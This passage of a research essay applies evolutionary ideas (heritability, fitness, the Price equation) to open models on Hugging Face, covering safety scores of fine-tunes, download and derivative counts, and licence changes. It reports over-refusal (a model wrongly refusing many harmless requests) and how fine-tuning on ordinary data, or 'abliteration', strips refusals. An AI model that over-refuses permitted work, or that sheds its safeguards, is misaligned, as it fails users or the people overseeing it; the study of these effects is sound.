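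These researchers chose the training data themselves, whereas *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face. It scored each model's safety out of 100 on five sets of harmful requests and compared the score with that of the instruction-trained model in the same family. On average, the eight Llama models scored 4.9 points lower than their family's instruction-trained model, and the four Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher. However, one of the eight Llama models is the ancestor of the instruction-trained model, the pretrained model that Meta built it from. Without that ancestor, the Llama models scored 3.1 points lower on average.

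Siblings differed widely around these averages. The seven remaining Llama models ranged from a gain of 6.2 points to a loss of 14.2, and the Qwen models from a gain of 18.5 to a loss of 13.5. The models' names were a poor guide to these changes, since an "abliterated" Llama, meant to refuse less, lost only 1.9 points, while a Qwen model for writing code lost 13.5. The Qwen model with the largest gain also scored almost 30 points lower on harmless requests, because it wrongly refused many more of them. A researcher who measured only refusals of harmful requests would have mistaken a general tendency to refuse for better judgement.

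Han and Takahashi picked models with informative cards and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their sample does not represent the hub. It also contains only two families of this size, too few to estimate a parent–offspring slope. None of these studies reports such a slope for refusals. A researcher could estimate one by applying the same tests to, say, a hundred base models and several public fine-tunes of each.

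Such a study would have to allow for noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five models fine-tuned in the same way differed in how harmful their answers were, so one fine-tune per method may give a misleading score. The study would also have to allow for damaged models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tunes whose incoherent answers led to unreliable safety ratings. A model may be rated safe because it can no longer answer a harmful request coherently, rather than because it still refuses.

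### Quantized copies

A quantized copy should behave much like its parent, because rounding does not train the model towards any new behaviour. The close match that Bin Adil and Aamir found supports this only indirectly, since they compared weights rather than behaviour. Small differences in weights can greatly change a model's refusals, as Guo and colleagues' fine-tunes show. To measure heritability through quantization, a researcher would have to give the same prompts to parents and their copies at each level of precision.

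Quantized copies can also distort an estimate for fine-tunes. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, a large part of model reuse on Hugging Face consists of converting models to smaller formats. Suppose every base model had the same mix of children as Granite, thirteen quantizations and five fine-tunes, and the slope was 1 for quantizations and 0.5 for fine-tunes. The slope for all children would be 0.86, mainly because most of those children are copies.

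### Merges

If merges simply averaged their parents' traits, they would follow what nineteenth-century biologists called blending inheritance. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that this was a problem for Darwin, because a rare favourable trait would lose half its strength at each cross with an ordinary partner and fade away before selection could spread it. Genes avoid this because a parent passes each one on whole or not at all. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) argues that Jenkin's problem returns when people average weights. If only one of N parents has learned something, its change to the weights enters the merge at 1/N of its original strength.

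Gilestro tested this by merging adapters that specialised in list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. On easy tasks, merges of the three outperformed every parent. With a base model of half a billion parameters, they answered 65 per cent of questions correctly, against 59 per cent for the best parent. With seven billion parameters, they scored 87 per cent against 81. On harder tasks, the seven-billion-parameter merge scored 41 per cent, the same as its best parent. Sending each question to the right specialist instead gave 50 per cent, so averaging the adapters had diluted their skills.

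The parents' average is thus an unreliable guide to a merge's abilities. The merges' advantage over that average depended on how hard the tasks were and whether the parents' habits were compatible, whereas a constant advantage would have left the slope unchanged. In another experiment, Gilestro taught two models opposite default orders for sorting a list. Each parent scored 23 to 25 per cent on the affected tasks, while three merges scored 2, 12 and 16 per cent. Parents that had learned unrelated skills merged well, even after much longer training. Two pairs of parents with equal scores can therefore have very different offspring.

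Repeated merging lowered accuracy in Gilestro's experiment, which followed three lineages for six generations as each learned one new skill per generation. The lineages ended with an average accuracy of 80 per cent when they never merged, 27 per cent when they had to merge with another lineage in every generation, and 66 per cent when they merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier. A slope from first-generation merges may therefore not hold for merges of merges.

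Gilestro also looked for ways to predict which merges would fail. Among the first pairs he tested, merges did worse when the parents' weights had changed in more similar ways (a rank correlation of 0.60). He then added pairs that had trained on the same prompts without learning conflicting answers, and the correlation fell to 0.03. The similarity had come from shared training data rather than from what made the parents incompatible.

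### Shared environment and cross-fostering

Shared training data is an example of what biologists call a shared environment. Parents and offspring may resemble each other because they live in similar conditions, and siblings because they grew up in the same nest. For models on a hub, the environment includes the uploader, the training data, the software and the model card template.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals vary less within a developer's series of models than between series. Llama models hardly ever produced unsafe text on a test about demographic groups. Llama 2 wrongly refused 6.6 per cent of harmless prompts, and Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 8.6 per cent. Qwen models had low rates of wrongful refusal in every generation tested. But Meta did not make Llama 3.1 from Llama 2's weights, so their resemblance must have another cause, such as similar safety training.

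Fine-tunes of unrelated base models could also come to resemble each other if their makers used outputs from the same teacher. In *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, a student model trained on the outputs of a teacher with a depressive tone acquired a weaker version of that tone. The experimenter trained a control student on another teacher's outputs to check whether distillation itself was the cause.

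A shared environment can also create a slope without inheritance. Suppose a cautious uploader chooses a base model that refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and trains it on data that would bring any model to 80 per cent. A less cautious uploader chooses one that refuses 50 per cent and uses data that would bring any model to 20 per cent. The offspring differ by 60 points and the parents by 40, so the slope is 1.5, although neither parent affected its offspring's refusals.

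Biologists separate the two influences by cross-fostering. They move eggs or newborn animals between nests and check whether the young, raised by foster parents, still resemble their genetic parents. For models, this means applying the same training data, with the same settings, to different base models. If each uploader in the example trained both base models, the children of each base would refuse 80 and 20 per cent, an average of 50, so the slope would fall to 0.

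Guo and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design. They used two families, Llama and Qwen, each in three versions: the developer's own, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000. They then trained all six on the same data, which included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

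| Parent | Before fine-tuning | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights trained | 100 Dolly examples, all weights trained | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 + 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 + 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3 | 63.6 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 + 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 + 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 16.7 |

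The slope of offspring on parents is −0.4 for the 100 Alpaca examples and 0.0 for the Dolly examples. But the standard errors are about 1.3 and 0.8, so neither estimate rules out a slope of 1. The parents' scores, which ranged from 0 to 7.3, were too similar to show whether differences between parents pass to their offspring. A better test would include parents that already answer many harmful requests.

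The table suggests that offspring inherit something their parents' scores do not measure. In both families, the version with 256 safety examples gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning but had the most unsafe child in every column. With adapters, the Llama children gave unsafe answers to 45 per cent of harmful requests on average and the Qwen children to 16 per cent, although the two groups of parents had almost the same scores. Base models may differ in how easily fine-tuning removes their refusals, as well as in how often they refuse.

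The training data also changed which family was safer. When the researchers trained all the weights on 100 examples, Qwen's children gave fewer unsafe answers on average than Llama's with Alpaca (68 per cent against 74), but more with Dolly (74 per cent against 67). Part of this reversal may be chance, since each condition had only two random seeds, but a cross-fostering study should still use several datasets because parents may rank differently under each.

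Hubs probably contain many unplanned experiments of this kind, since some uploaders train several base models on the same dataset and record its name in the metadata. A researcher could group fine-tunes by uploader and dataset, subtract the group's average parent score from each parent's score and its average offspring score from each offspring's, and calculate the slope from the differences. This removes any effect that the uploader and dataset have on all the fine-tunes in a group, but not the effect of settings the uploader adjusted for each base model. The best groups would therefore be those whose model cards also record the same learning rate, number of training steps and training method.

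## Measuring reproductive success: derivatives, downloads and likes

Selection requires inheritance and differences in fitness, the number of offspring an individual leaves. This number depends on what counts as an offspring. Ornithologists can count eggs, fledged chicks or offspring that survive to breed, and a bird that does well by one count may do badly by another. Similarly, the fitness of IBM's Granite 3.1 is 146 if all descendants count, 18 if only children count, 5 if only fine-tuned children count, and 2 if those fine-tuned children must also have children of their own.

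The figure of 146 is the least suitable measure of fitness, because it counts descendants from more than one generation and fitness should be measured over one. Counting all descendants credits IBM's model with what other developers achieved. It also favours older models, which have had time for more generations.

### Reproduction, use and attention

The number of derivatives is the only public count on a hub that measures reproduction, because a derivative has its own place in the family tree and can have descendants. Only fine-tunes, adapters and merges count as offspring in a study of behaviour, but a study of licences can also include copies.

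Many derivatives are tests or abandoned experiments. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 leading open language models, counts only derivatives with more than five downloads and leaves out copies repackaged for personal computers. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, the download threshold is meant to pick out meaningful fine-tunes. But it also makes the count of offspring depend partly on downloads, and recent derivatives are less likely to meet it because they have had less time to be downloaded.

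A stricter measure counts only derivatives that have their own derivatives, much as some ornithologists count only offspring that breed. This removes most throwaway uploads, but it leaves few cases, since most recorded lineages on the hub are short. It also takes longer to measure, and it credits the parent model for good work by the derivative's developer.

Downloads mainly measure use. Every download also copies the weights, so a researcher counting copies of a model might treat downloads as reproduction. But individual copies aren't recorded, so researchers can't see whether their owners altered them, and a copy has no descendants on the hub unless someone uploads one.

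Likes measure attention. A user can like a model without downloading it, and Hugging Face notes that people also use likes to find a model again.

| Measure | What it mainly records | What can raise it without more reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| All descendants | Size of a lineage | Age; one successful descendant |
| All children | Reproduction, including copying | Repackaging in many formats |
| Fine-tunes, adapters and merges | Reproduction with change | Test uploads and spam |
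| Children with children | Reproduction that continues | Age; skill of the children's makers |
| Downloads | Use | Automated requests |
| Likes | Attention | Publicity |

Downloads cannot stand in for derivatives as a measure of reproductive success, because people publish more derivatives per download of some models than of others. Lambert and Brand put cumulative downloads in March 2026 at 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen models, about twice the 476 million for Meta's Llama models. According to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in August 2026, 4.7 times as many as Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Dividing the March downloads by the August derivatives gives about 6,200 downloads per derivative for Qwen and 14,800 for Llama.

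### How Hugging Face counts downloads

A model can consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for only a few designated files. For many models, this is a small configuration file that software reads before it loads the weights. Requests from both people and programs count, and a program may make one every time it starts.

Automated requests can keep an obsolete model's download count high for years. Programmers often set up tests that run whenever they change their code, and tests of language-model software need a model to load. A small, old one is convenient because it loads quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta that hardly anyone uses now. It is still downloaded automatically by the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Lambert and Brand suspect that small models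 with unusual designs also get extra downloads this way, because programmers choose one to represent all models of that design.

Downloads can also understate use. A company may download a model once, store it on its own servers and answer millions of requests with it. Lambert and Brand therefore looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models and publishes how much text each one processes. Qwen leads in downloads, but in January 2026 DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model use on OpenRouter, at 31 per cent. Meta's recorded share had fallen from 37 per cent to zero in a year, though its true share may have been slightly above zero because the figures cover only the ten most used open models each month. Developers were still building on Meta's Llama models, which accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives.

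### Cleaning the counts

*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal records, which allow more careful counting than the public totals. It counts at most one download per user per model per day, so a program that requests a file a thousand times in a day adds only one. It then drops models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removes more than half of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4 per cent of downloads.

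Limiting each user to one download a day does not remove downloads from tests that run every day. The study therefore counts a download only if it happened within a year of the model's release. Without this limit, old models such as BERT and CLIP weigh much more heavily in the results. The study's main trend, in which downloads became less concentrated in a few models and then more concentrated again in 2025, remains with a six-month limit.

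Measuring fitness over a fixed period after release gives old and new models the same time to reproduce, provided that every model in the comparison has been out at least that long. The right length may differ between measures, because interest in a model typically lasts about six weeks, but developers may take months to train and publish derivatives.

The study also credits downloads of derivatives to the developers of their base models, by following parent links from the downloaded model until it reaches one with no known parent. Suppose A is a base model, B is a fine-tune of A, and C is a quantization of B. A download of C counts for A's developer, and B's developer gets no credit. If a merge has several parents, the study follows only the first one listed on its model card. This is a reasonable way to measure a company's influence, but a researcher studying selection needs to know how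 well B did. If B's maker fine-tuned A to stop refusing requests and thousands of people downloaded C as a result, crediting A's developer would hide the effect of that change.

The download history covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected it. It omits deleted models, which may have been less successful.

Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their older data with a rule based on the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. A common version of the rule flags any value that lies more than a set multiple of this range above the top of that middle half. If a model's daily downloads fell between 1,000 and 1,400 on the middle half of days, the range would be 400, and a multiple of 2.5 would flag any day with more than 2,400 downloads. Such a rule catches spikes caused by runaway programs, but it can also flag a real surge of interest.

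Since August 2025, Lambert and Brand have added unfiltered monthly figures to the filtered total. They report especially fast growth in total downloads after that date, some of which could come from spikes the earlier filter would have removed. Comparing two models' downloads is safest when both figures date from before the change or both from after it.

### How well the measures agree

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared downloads and likes for 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means the two measures put models in the same order and 0 means the orders have no overall relation. A model's rank by likes is therefore a poor guide to its rank by downloads.

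The likes and downloads disagree partly because the downloads cover the previous 30 days, whereas the likes have accumulated since each model's upload. A model that was famous in 2023 keeps its likes after people stop using it. Likes and downloads counted over the same period might agree better.

The sample also leaves out most of the hub. Wu and colleagues began with 2.67 million models and excluded those less than six months old and those smaller than 300 mebibytes, which left 967,002. They then required at least two likes, which removed 93 per cent of those. The correlation therefore describes models that had already attracted some attention, and it may differ for the rest.

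Quantized models showed contrasting patterns in downloads and likes, as one would expect if people like the original but download a smaller copy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, has far fewer downloads than its quantization. Researchers who measured fitness by downloads and treated each page as a separate model would conclude that the quantization was fitter, although the weights are nearly the same.

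Downloads and likes were both higher for models with longer model cards and more code examples. Good documentation may help people use a model, or developers who write good documentation may also make better models. In either case, a researcher who used downloads or likes to measure fitness could mistake an effect of the documentation for an effect of the weights.

An older study, *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024), found that 71 per cent of 348,181 models had no downloads and 91 per cent had no likes, using data collected in October 2023. Most kinds of activity on a model's page were only weakly correlated with one another, but likes had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of people who had contributed to a model or started a discussion about it. The study used Pearson correlations, which a few extremely popular models can dominate, so its results are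 not directly comparable with the 0.36 that Wu and colleagues found.

None of these studies reports a correlation between derivatives and either downloads or likes for individual models, which is the figure a study of selection would need most. A researcher could calculate it from public data by counting each model's fine-tunes, downloads and likes over its first year. Public pages do not show past monthly downloads, so the researcher would need regular snapshots like those Lambert and Brand have taken daily since July 2025.

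### Conflicting totals

Published totals for Qwen's derivatives differ by a factor of two. Hugging Face gave a total of 151,448 in its Summer 2026 report, published on 14 August. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000.

Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of a derivative. In its Spring 2026 report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. If the broader count was still about 1.8 times the narrower one in August, it would have been around 270,000. The remaining 30,000 or more could be on other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

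Copies of Qwen models complicate the count further. In the Summer report, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. This community account publishes quantized models and versions ready for fine-tuning, many of them based on Qwen. A fine-tune that names only Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model as its parent counts toward Unsloth's total rather than Qwen's, unless the researcher counts by set of weights instead of by account.

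Hugging Face's own figures are consistent over time. At the Summer report's rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, the total would have reached 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November. The Fall report's total is more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article.

Both totals combine many models, so neither measures the fitness of a single one. According to Fortune, Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, so even the 151,448 derivatives average fewer than 330 per model. A developer can accumulate many derivatives by releasing many models, even if none is unusually successful.

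Hugging Face's reports also differ on the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads. The Spring 2026 report put it at about half, while the Summer report, according to theCUBE Research, put it at 85.6 per cent. This looks like a sharp rise in download inequality within a few months, perhaps because the hub had filled with new models that few people had found yet.

But new uploads cannot explain the difference, so the reports more likely counted downloads differently or covered different sets of models. The Spring figure resembles the one in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025. A year later the hub had 2.96 million models, and if 85.6 per cent were below the threshold, only about 426,000 had reached it. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so more than 400,000 models that had reached it would have had to disappear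 from the hub.

The Spring report also states that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives this figure for a group of 2,875 models, each of which ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. The share of the top 200 must therefore be smaller.

By any of these measures, success is heavily concentrated in a small share of models. In the Summer report, 1.5 per cent of models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. In October 2023, Osborne and colleagues found that 1 per cent of models accounted for 99 per cent of downloads.

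### A curve for adoption over time

Because fine-tunes accumulate over months, a count on any one date depends on a model's age. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to describe the whole process with a curve that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tunes a model has t months after its release is

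c(t) = m (exp[λ Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The constant m sets the scale, and Bhandari and colleagues fix it at 1. They fit the other three parameters separately for each model:

- μ, or "immediacy", determines how soon the rise comes.
- σ, or "longevity", determines how gradual it is.
- λ, or "relative fitness", determines the final total.

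As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the number of fine-tunes approaches e^λ − 1. For example, if λ is 6 and μ and σ are both 1, a model will have 19 fine-tunes after 2.7 months, 266 after a year and never more than 402. Raising λ to 7 increases the limit to 1,096. Each additional unit of λ multiplies the limit by about 2.7, so small errors in λ cause large errors in the forecast.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well, but their estimates for the 50 models with the most fine-tunes are unstable. The fitting procedure failed for ten of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and returned the same three values each time. With those values, some of the most popular base models on the hub would never have a single fine-tune. For another ten models, λ was between 32,000 and 528,000. The value for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper-small implies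 a limit on its number of fine-tunes that is about 128,000 digits long.

Even some estimates that look moderate are impossible. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, λ is 21.2, which implies a limit of 1.7 billion fine-tunes. With the published values of all three parameters, the equation gives 6.4 million fine-tunes after the first year, twice the number of models on the whole hub in late 2026.

Part of the problem is that the early section of a curve is a poor guide to where it will level off. A curve that rises quickly towards a low limit can look almost the same for the first few months as one that rises slowly towards a high limit. A researcher could make the estimates more stable by fitting curves only to models whose growth has clearly slowed, or by ruling out implausible values in advance.

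The same difficulty affected a forecast of downloads. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, to predict that it would have 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. By the start of March, about 40 days after the release, all the Chinese models that Lambert and Brand track had a combined 97 million downloads. A year later they had 1.15 billion, still less than the forecast for R1 alone.

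Other counts also show that the forecast was far too high. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, R1 accounts for 2.8 per cent of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The study covers 2.2 billion downloads since 2020, so by its count R1 had at most about 62 million. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that a group of small Qwen2.5 models, among the most downloaded recent models on the hub, together had just over 750 million downloads in all of 2025.

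Even a perfect estimate of λ would not explain why a model succeeded. Bhandari and colleagues describe λ as a model's inherent influence relative to others, but they calculate it from the number of fine-tunes, so it is circular to say that a model has many fine-tunes because its λ is high. Suppose two developers release identical models and a well-known programmer happens to recommend one of them. If the recommended model gets ten times as many fine-tunes, its fitted λ will be higher, even though both models have the same traits.

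Bhandari and colleagues conclude that company strategy and other outside factors affect how widely people adopt a model. To show that a trait raises fitness, a researcher has to measure the trait separately and test whether models with it have more offspring than otherwise similar models without it. An estimate of λ could at most serve as the measure of offspring in that test.

### The opportunity for selection

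If every model left the same number of offspring, selection would be impossible. Biologists measure how much room there is for it with the opportunity for selection,

I = Var(w) / mean(w)²,

where w is fitness. Suppose five models leave 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 fine-tunes. The mean is 2 and the variance is 9.2, so I is 9.2 / 4 = 2.3. Dividing by the square of the mean makes it possible to compare populations with different average numbers of offspring.

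Bhandari and colleagues report that 52 of 4,121 base models account for 80 per cent of all fine-tunes. This is enough to calculate a minimum for I. The variance is smallest if the 52 models share their 80 per cent equally and the other 4,069 share the remaining 20 per cent equally. Each of the 52 then has 63.4 times the average number of fine-tunes, and each of the others has 0.2 times the average. The result is

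I = (52 × 63.4² + 4,069 × 0.2026²) / 4,121 − 1 ≈ 50.

The true value must be higher, because fine-tunes are not spread equally within either group. For downloads, where 249 of 714,018 models account for 80 per cent of the total, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 1,800.

These two figures differ partly because they cover different populations. The first includes only 4,121 base models. If a researcher treated all 714,018 models as potential parents and the rest had no fine-tunes, the minimum for fine-tunes would rise from 50 to about 8,800. A published value of I therefore means little without a rule for which models count as potential parents. One reasonable rule is to include every model whose weights a developer could have fine-tuned during the period, whether or not anyone did.

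The opportunity for selection limits how far selection can move any trait in one generation. If researchers average a trait over all potential parents, and then again with each parent weighted by its number of offspring, the second average differs from the first by

r √I

standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the trait and fitness. With I at 50, the largest possible shift is about seven standard deviations. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a correlation with fitness of −0.1, the shift is a fall of about 11 points. How much of this fall reaches the offspring depends on the slope of offspring on parents. If refusals have no correlation with fitness, the shift is zero however large I is.

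A large I can also arise from differences in age alone, without any trait affecting reproduction. Suppose every model gains ten fine-tunes a month, and half are one month old and half are 19 months old. The younger models have 10 fine-tunes each and the older ones have 190, which gives an I of 0.81 even though all of them reproduce at the same rate. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, so age probably matters a great deal for cumulative counts.

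Luck also produces variance, and the amount depends on how people choose base models and publish fine-tunes. If each fine-tuner picked a base model at random, independently of the others, and the average model had 50 fine-tunes, *I* would be only 0.02. If automated uploaders each picked a model at random but published 1,000 fine-tunes of it at once, *I* would be 20 with the same average. *I* could be even higher if early popularity attracted more users.

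Researchers can remove some of this variance before looking for selection. Counting only fine-tunes from a model's first year removes much of the effect of age. Counting distinct uploaders instead of files keeps one uploader's large batch from inflating a model's total. Researchers could also split the uploaders into two groups at random and check whether the same base models attract many fine-tunes in both. An effect of a model's traits would appear in both groups, while luck in individual choices would mostly differ between them. However, the effects of a famous developer or a prominent place on the hub would also appear in both, so this check cannot separate them from the effects of traits.

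## Separating selection from biased copying

Transmission bias can make a trait more common on a hub even if models that have it leave no more offspring than other models. Transmission bias and selection can also work against each other, so a trait's rising frequency does not show that selection favours it.

### The Price equation

George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a two-page paper on genetics, contains an equation that separates the two exactly. Suppose there are N potential parents. Parent i has the trait value z_i and leaves w_i offspring, whose average trait value is z_i + Δz_i. To average the trait over all offspring, count each parent's offspring average once for every offspring it has:

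mean z of offspring = Σ w_i (z_i + Δz_i) / Σ w_i.

Dividing top and bottom by N turns the sums into averages over parents, written E:

mean z of offspring = E(wz) / mean(w) + E(w Δz) / mean(w).

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so E(wz) = Cov(w, z) + mean(w) × mean(z). Substituting this and subtracting the parents' average, mean(z), gives

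change in mean(z) = Cov(w, z) / mean(w) + E(w Δz) / mean(w).

The part with the covariance is the selection term, which is positive if parents with higher values of the trait leave more offspring. The other part is the transmission term, which is the average change from parent to child, weighted by each parent's number of children.

Price pointed out that the same algebra works outside genetics. For example, students who complete a course may have a higher average IQ than those who began it, either because students with lower IQs dropped out (the selection term) or because the course raised the IQs of those who stayed (the transmission term). Geneticists had used the covariance on its own, but Frank (1995) notes that this leaves an unspecified error, whereas the full equation is always exact. It is exact because it only divides the total change into two terms, which is possible however inheritance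 works, so it cannot explain why either term has a particular value.

### A licence that spreads against selection

Suppose five of ten parent models have restrictive licences and the other five have permissive ones. The restrictive models leave more offspring, but most people who build on them switch to a permissive licence.

| | Restrictive parents | Permissive parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
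| Parents | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Offspring | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Offspring with a permissive licence | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Let z be 1 for a permissive licence and 0 for a restrictive one. The average parent leaves 2 offspring. Only the permissive parents' offspring count towards E(wz), so it is 8/10 and the covariance is 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.2. Dividing by the average of 2 offspring gives a selection term of −0.10. Nine offspring changed from 0 to 1, so E(w Δz) is 9/10, and dividing by 2 again gives a transmission term of 0.45. The share of permissive licences therefore rises from 50 to 85 per cent, with selection contributing −10 percentage points and transmission bias +45.

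In this example, permissive licences hinder models' reproduction even though the permissive share rises. Someone who saw only the rise might conclude the opposite, which would also lead to a bad forecast. If uploaders stopped switching licences and each type of parent kept leaving as many offspring as before, the permissive share would fall from 85 per cent to 79 per cent in the next generation.

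### Changes from parent to child on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues' findings about licences, languages, documentation and tasks all come from comparing a child model with its parent. For licences, they took each pair among the twenty most common and recorded which way uploaders switched more often. They then looked for the order of all twenty that fit as many of these directions as possible. The best order agrees with 132 of 140 directions and with 84 per cent of individual changes. Licences that companies wrote for their own models, such as Google's for Gemma and Meta's for Llama 3.1, come near the beginning. Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences come later.

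Some of these switches may break the parent's terms. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, such as sexually explicit chatbots. But derivatives of Gemma models most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions.

The changes affect about 15 per cent of links, which is enough to matter. If every change had crossed the line between restrictive and permissive, with 84 per cent going forward in the order and 16 per cent backward, the transmission term would be about +10 percentage points per generation.

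These figures do not show whether the selection term is positive or negative, and it could easily be as large as the 10 points. For fine-tunes of base models, the opportunity for selection is at least 50, so if half the parents had permissive licences, a correlation of only −0.03 between having such a licence and the number of offspring would cancel those 10 points.

Laufer and colleagues found that large base models tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few. They also found an overwhelming movement towards English, partly because of how they count changes. They record a change from every language the child drops to every language the child lists. If a parent lists English, French, German and Spanish and its child lists only English, they record three changes towards English, although both models support English. In the Price equation, this link contributes nothing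 to the transmission term for English support and −1 to the term for French support. The movement towards English may therefore largely reflect the loss of other languages.

When a parent and child model both have cards, the child's card is about 5,000 characters shorter than the parent's, or roughly half as long. The parents' cards must therefore average about 10,000 characters, counting each parent once per child, while the average card on the whole hub has 3,576. If every model with a card is a potential parent, the selection term is about +6,400 characters and the transmission term is about −5,000. This would mean that uploaders build on well-documented models but document their own work briefly.

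This calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures and mixes models of all ages. A positive selection term also does not mean that long cards attract developers. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995) gives the example of a prospector who picks out rocks with visible gold. If gold and silver occur together, the chosen rocks will also be rich in silver, although the prospector never looked for it. Similarly, long cards may accompany whatever attracts developers, such as a famous company's name.

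Ninety-five per cent of the changes in task tags follow a single order, from general tasks such as filling in hidden words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that lineages repeat the stages by which developers build a machine-learning system.

Such a pattern could persist even under the strongest possible selection against the later tasks. Suppose developers turn every word-filling model they download into a classifier, and nobody builds on classifiers. New classifiers would keep appearing as long as people made them from word-filling models, even though no classifier had ever left a descendant.

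### From directional change to environmental pressure

Laufer and colleagues infer from these patterns that models are evolving in response to environmental pressures. They suggest, for example, that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, and that there is a formidable market for English-language products. The inference has four steps:

1. Children differ from their parents in consistent directions.
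2. Something in the models' surroundings, such as a market or developers' habits, causes these differences.
3. Such a cause is an environmental pressure.
4. Models are therefore evolving in response to environmental pressures.

The evidence for consistent directions is good but weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose each order to fit the data. With only three licences and a coin toss deciding each pair's direction, the best order would still agree with 92 per cent of the directions on average. With twenty licences, coin tosses would produce much less agreement than the 94 per cent that Laufer and colleagues found, so the directions are probably real.

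The cause of the licence changes is less clear, because the number in each direction depends on how many children each kind of parent has. Suppose restrictive models have 900 children and permissive models have 100, and one child in ten switches to the other kind of licence in both groups. There will be 90 switches towards permissive licences and 10 towards restrictive ones. Uploaders are equally likely to drop either kind, so the imbalance comes entirely from restrictive models having more children. Finding out whether uploaders prefer permissive licences requires comparing the switching rates of the two groups.

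Laufer and colleagues warn that some of the changes may also reflect Hugging Face's automatic documentation and changes to its model card fields. A child model's card may list fewer languages than its parent's even if the child can still handle all of them.

The third step relies on an ambiguity in the word "pressure". In biology, a selection pressure is a condition under which some variants leave more offspring than others. A developer who replaces the Gemma licence with Apache 2.0 may be responding to pressure in the ordinary sense, such as customers who want a permissive licence. But this does not show that the relabelled model will leave more offspring than it would have under the Gemma licence. The conclusion is correct if "evolving" means only that traits change in a consistent direction from parent to child, but the argument does not show that selection causes the change.

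To estimate selection, a researcher would need the traits of all potential parents on a starting date, including those that never had children, and how many children each one had over a fixed period. The covariance between traits and number of children would give the selection term. Laufer and colleagues' public dataset records licences, upload dates and parent links, so it has much of the necessary data.

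Comparing siblings could help show whether the licence itself matters. Some fine-tunes of a Gemma model keep its licence and others switch to Apache 2.0. All of them started from the same weights, so the parent's quality or fame cannot explain why one group leaves more offspring than the other. The uploaders may still differ, for instance if more experienced developers are more careful to keep the original licence.

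### Uploaders' choices as selection

A defender of the inference could reply that uploaders are a model's environment, so their preferences are selection pressures. This is partly right, because Price deliberately defined selection in *The Nature of Selection* to include choices by intelligent agents. On his definition, selection occurs whenever a process produces a new set from an old one and the amount each old member contributes is non-randomly related to that member's properties.

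One of his examples is Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*. The composer saw an exhibition of sketches in 1874 and wrote music about some of them, giving some pictures more bars than others. If he wrote more music about gloomy pictures, he selected for gloom. By the same reasoning, developers who prefer to fine-tune permissively licensed models select for permissive licences.

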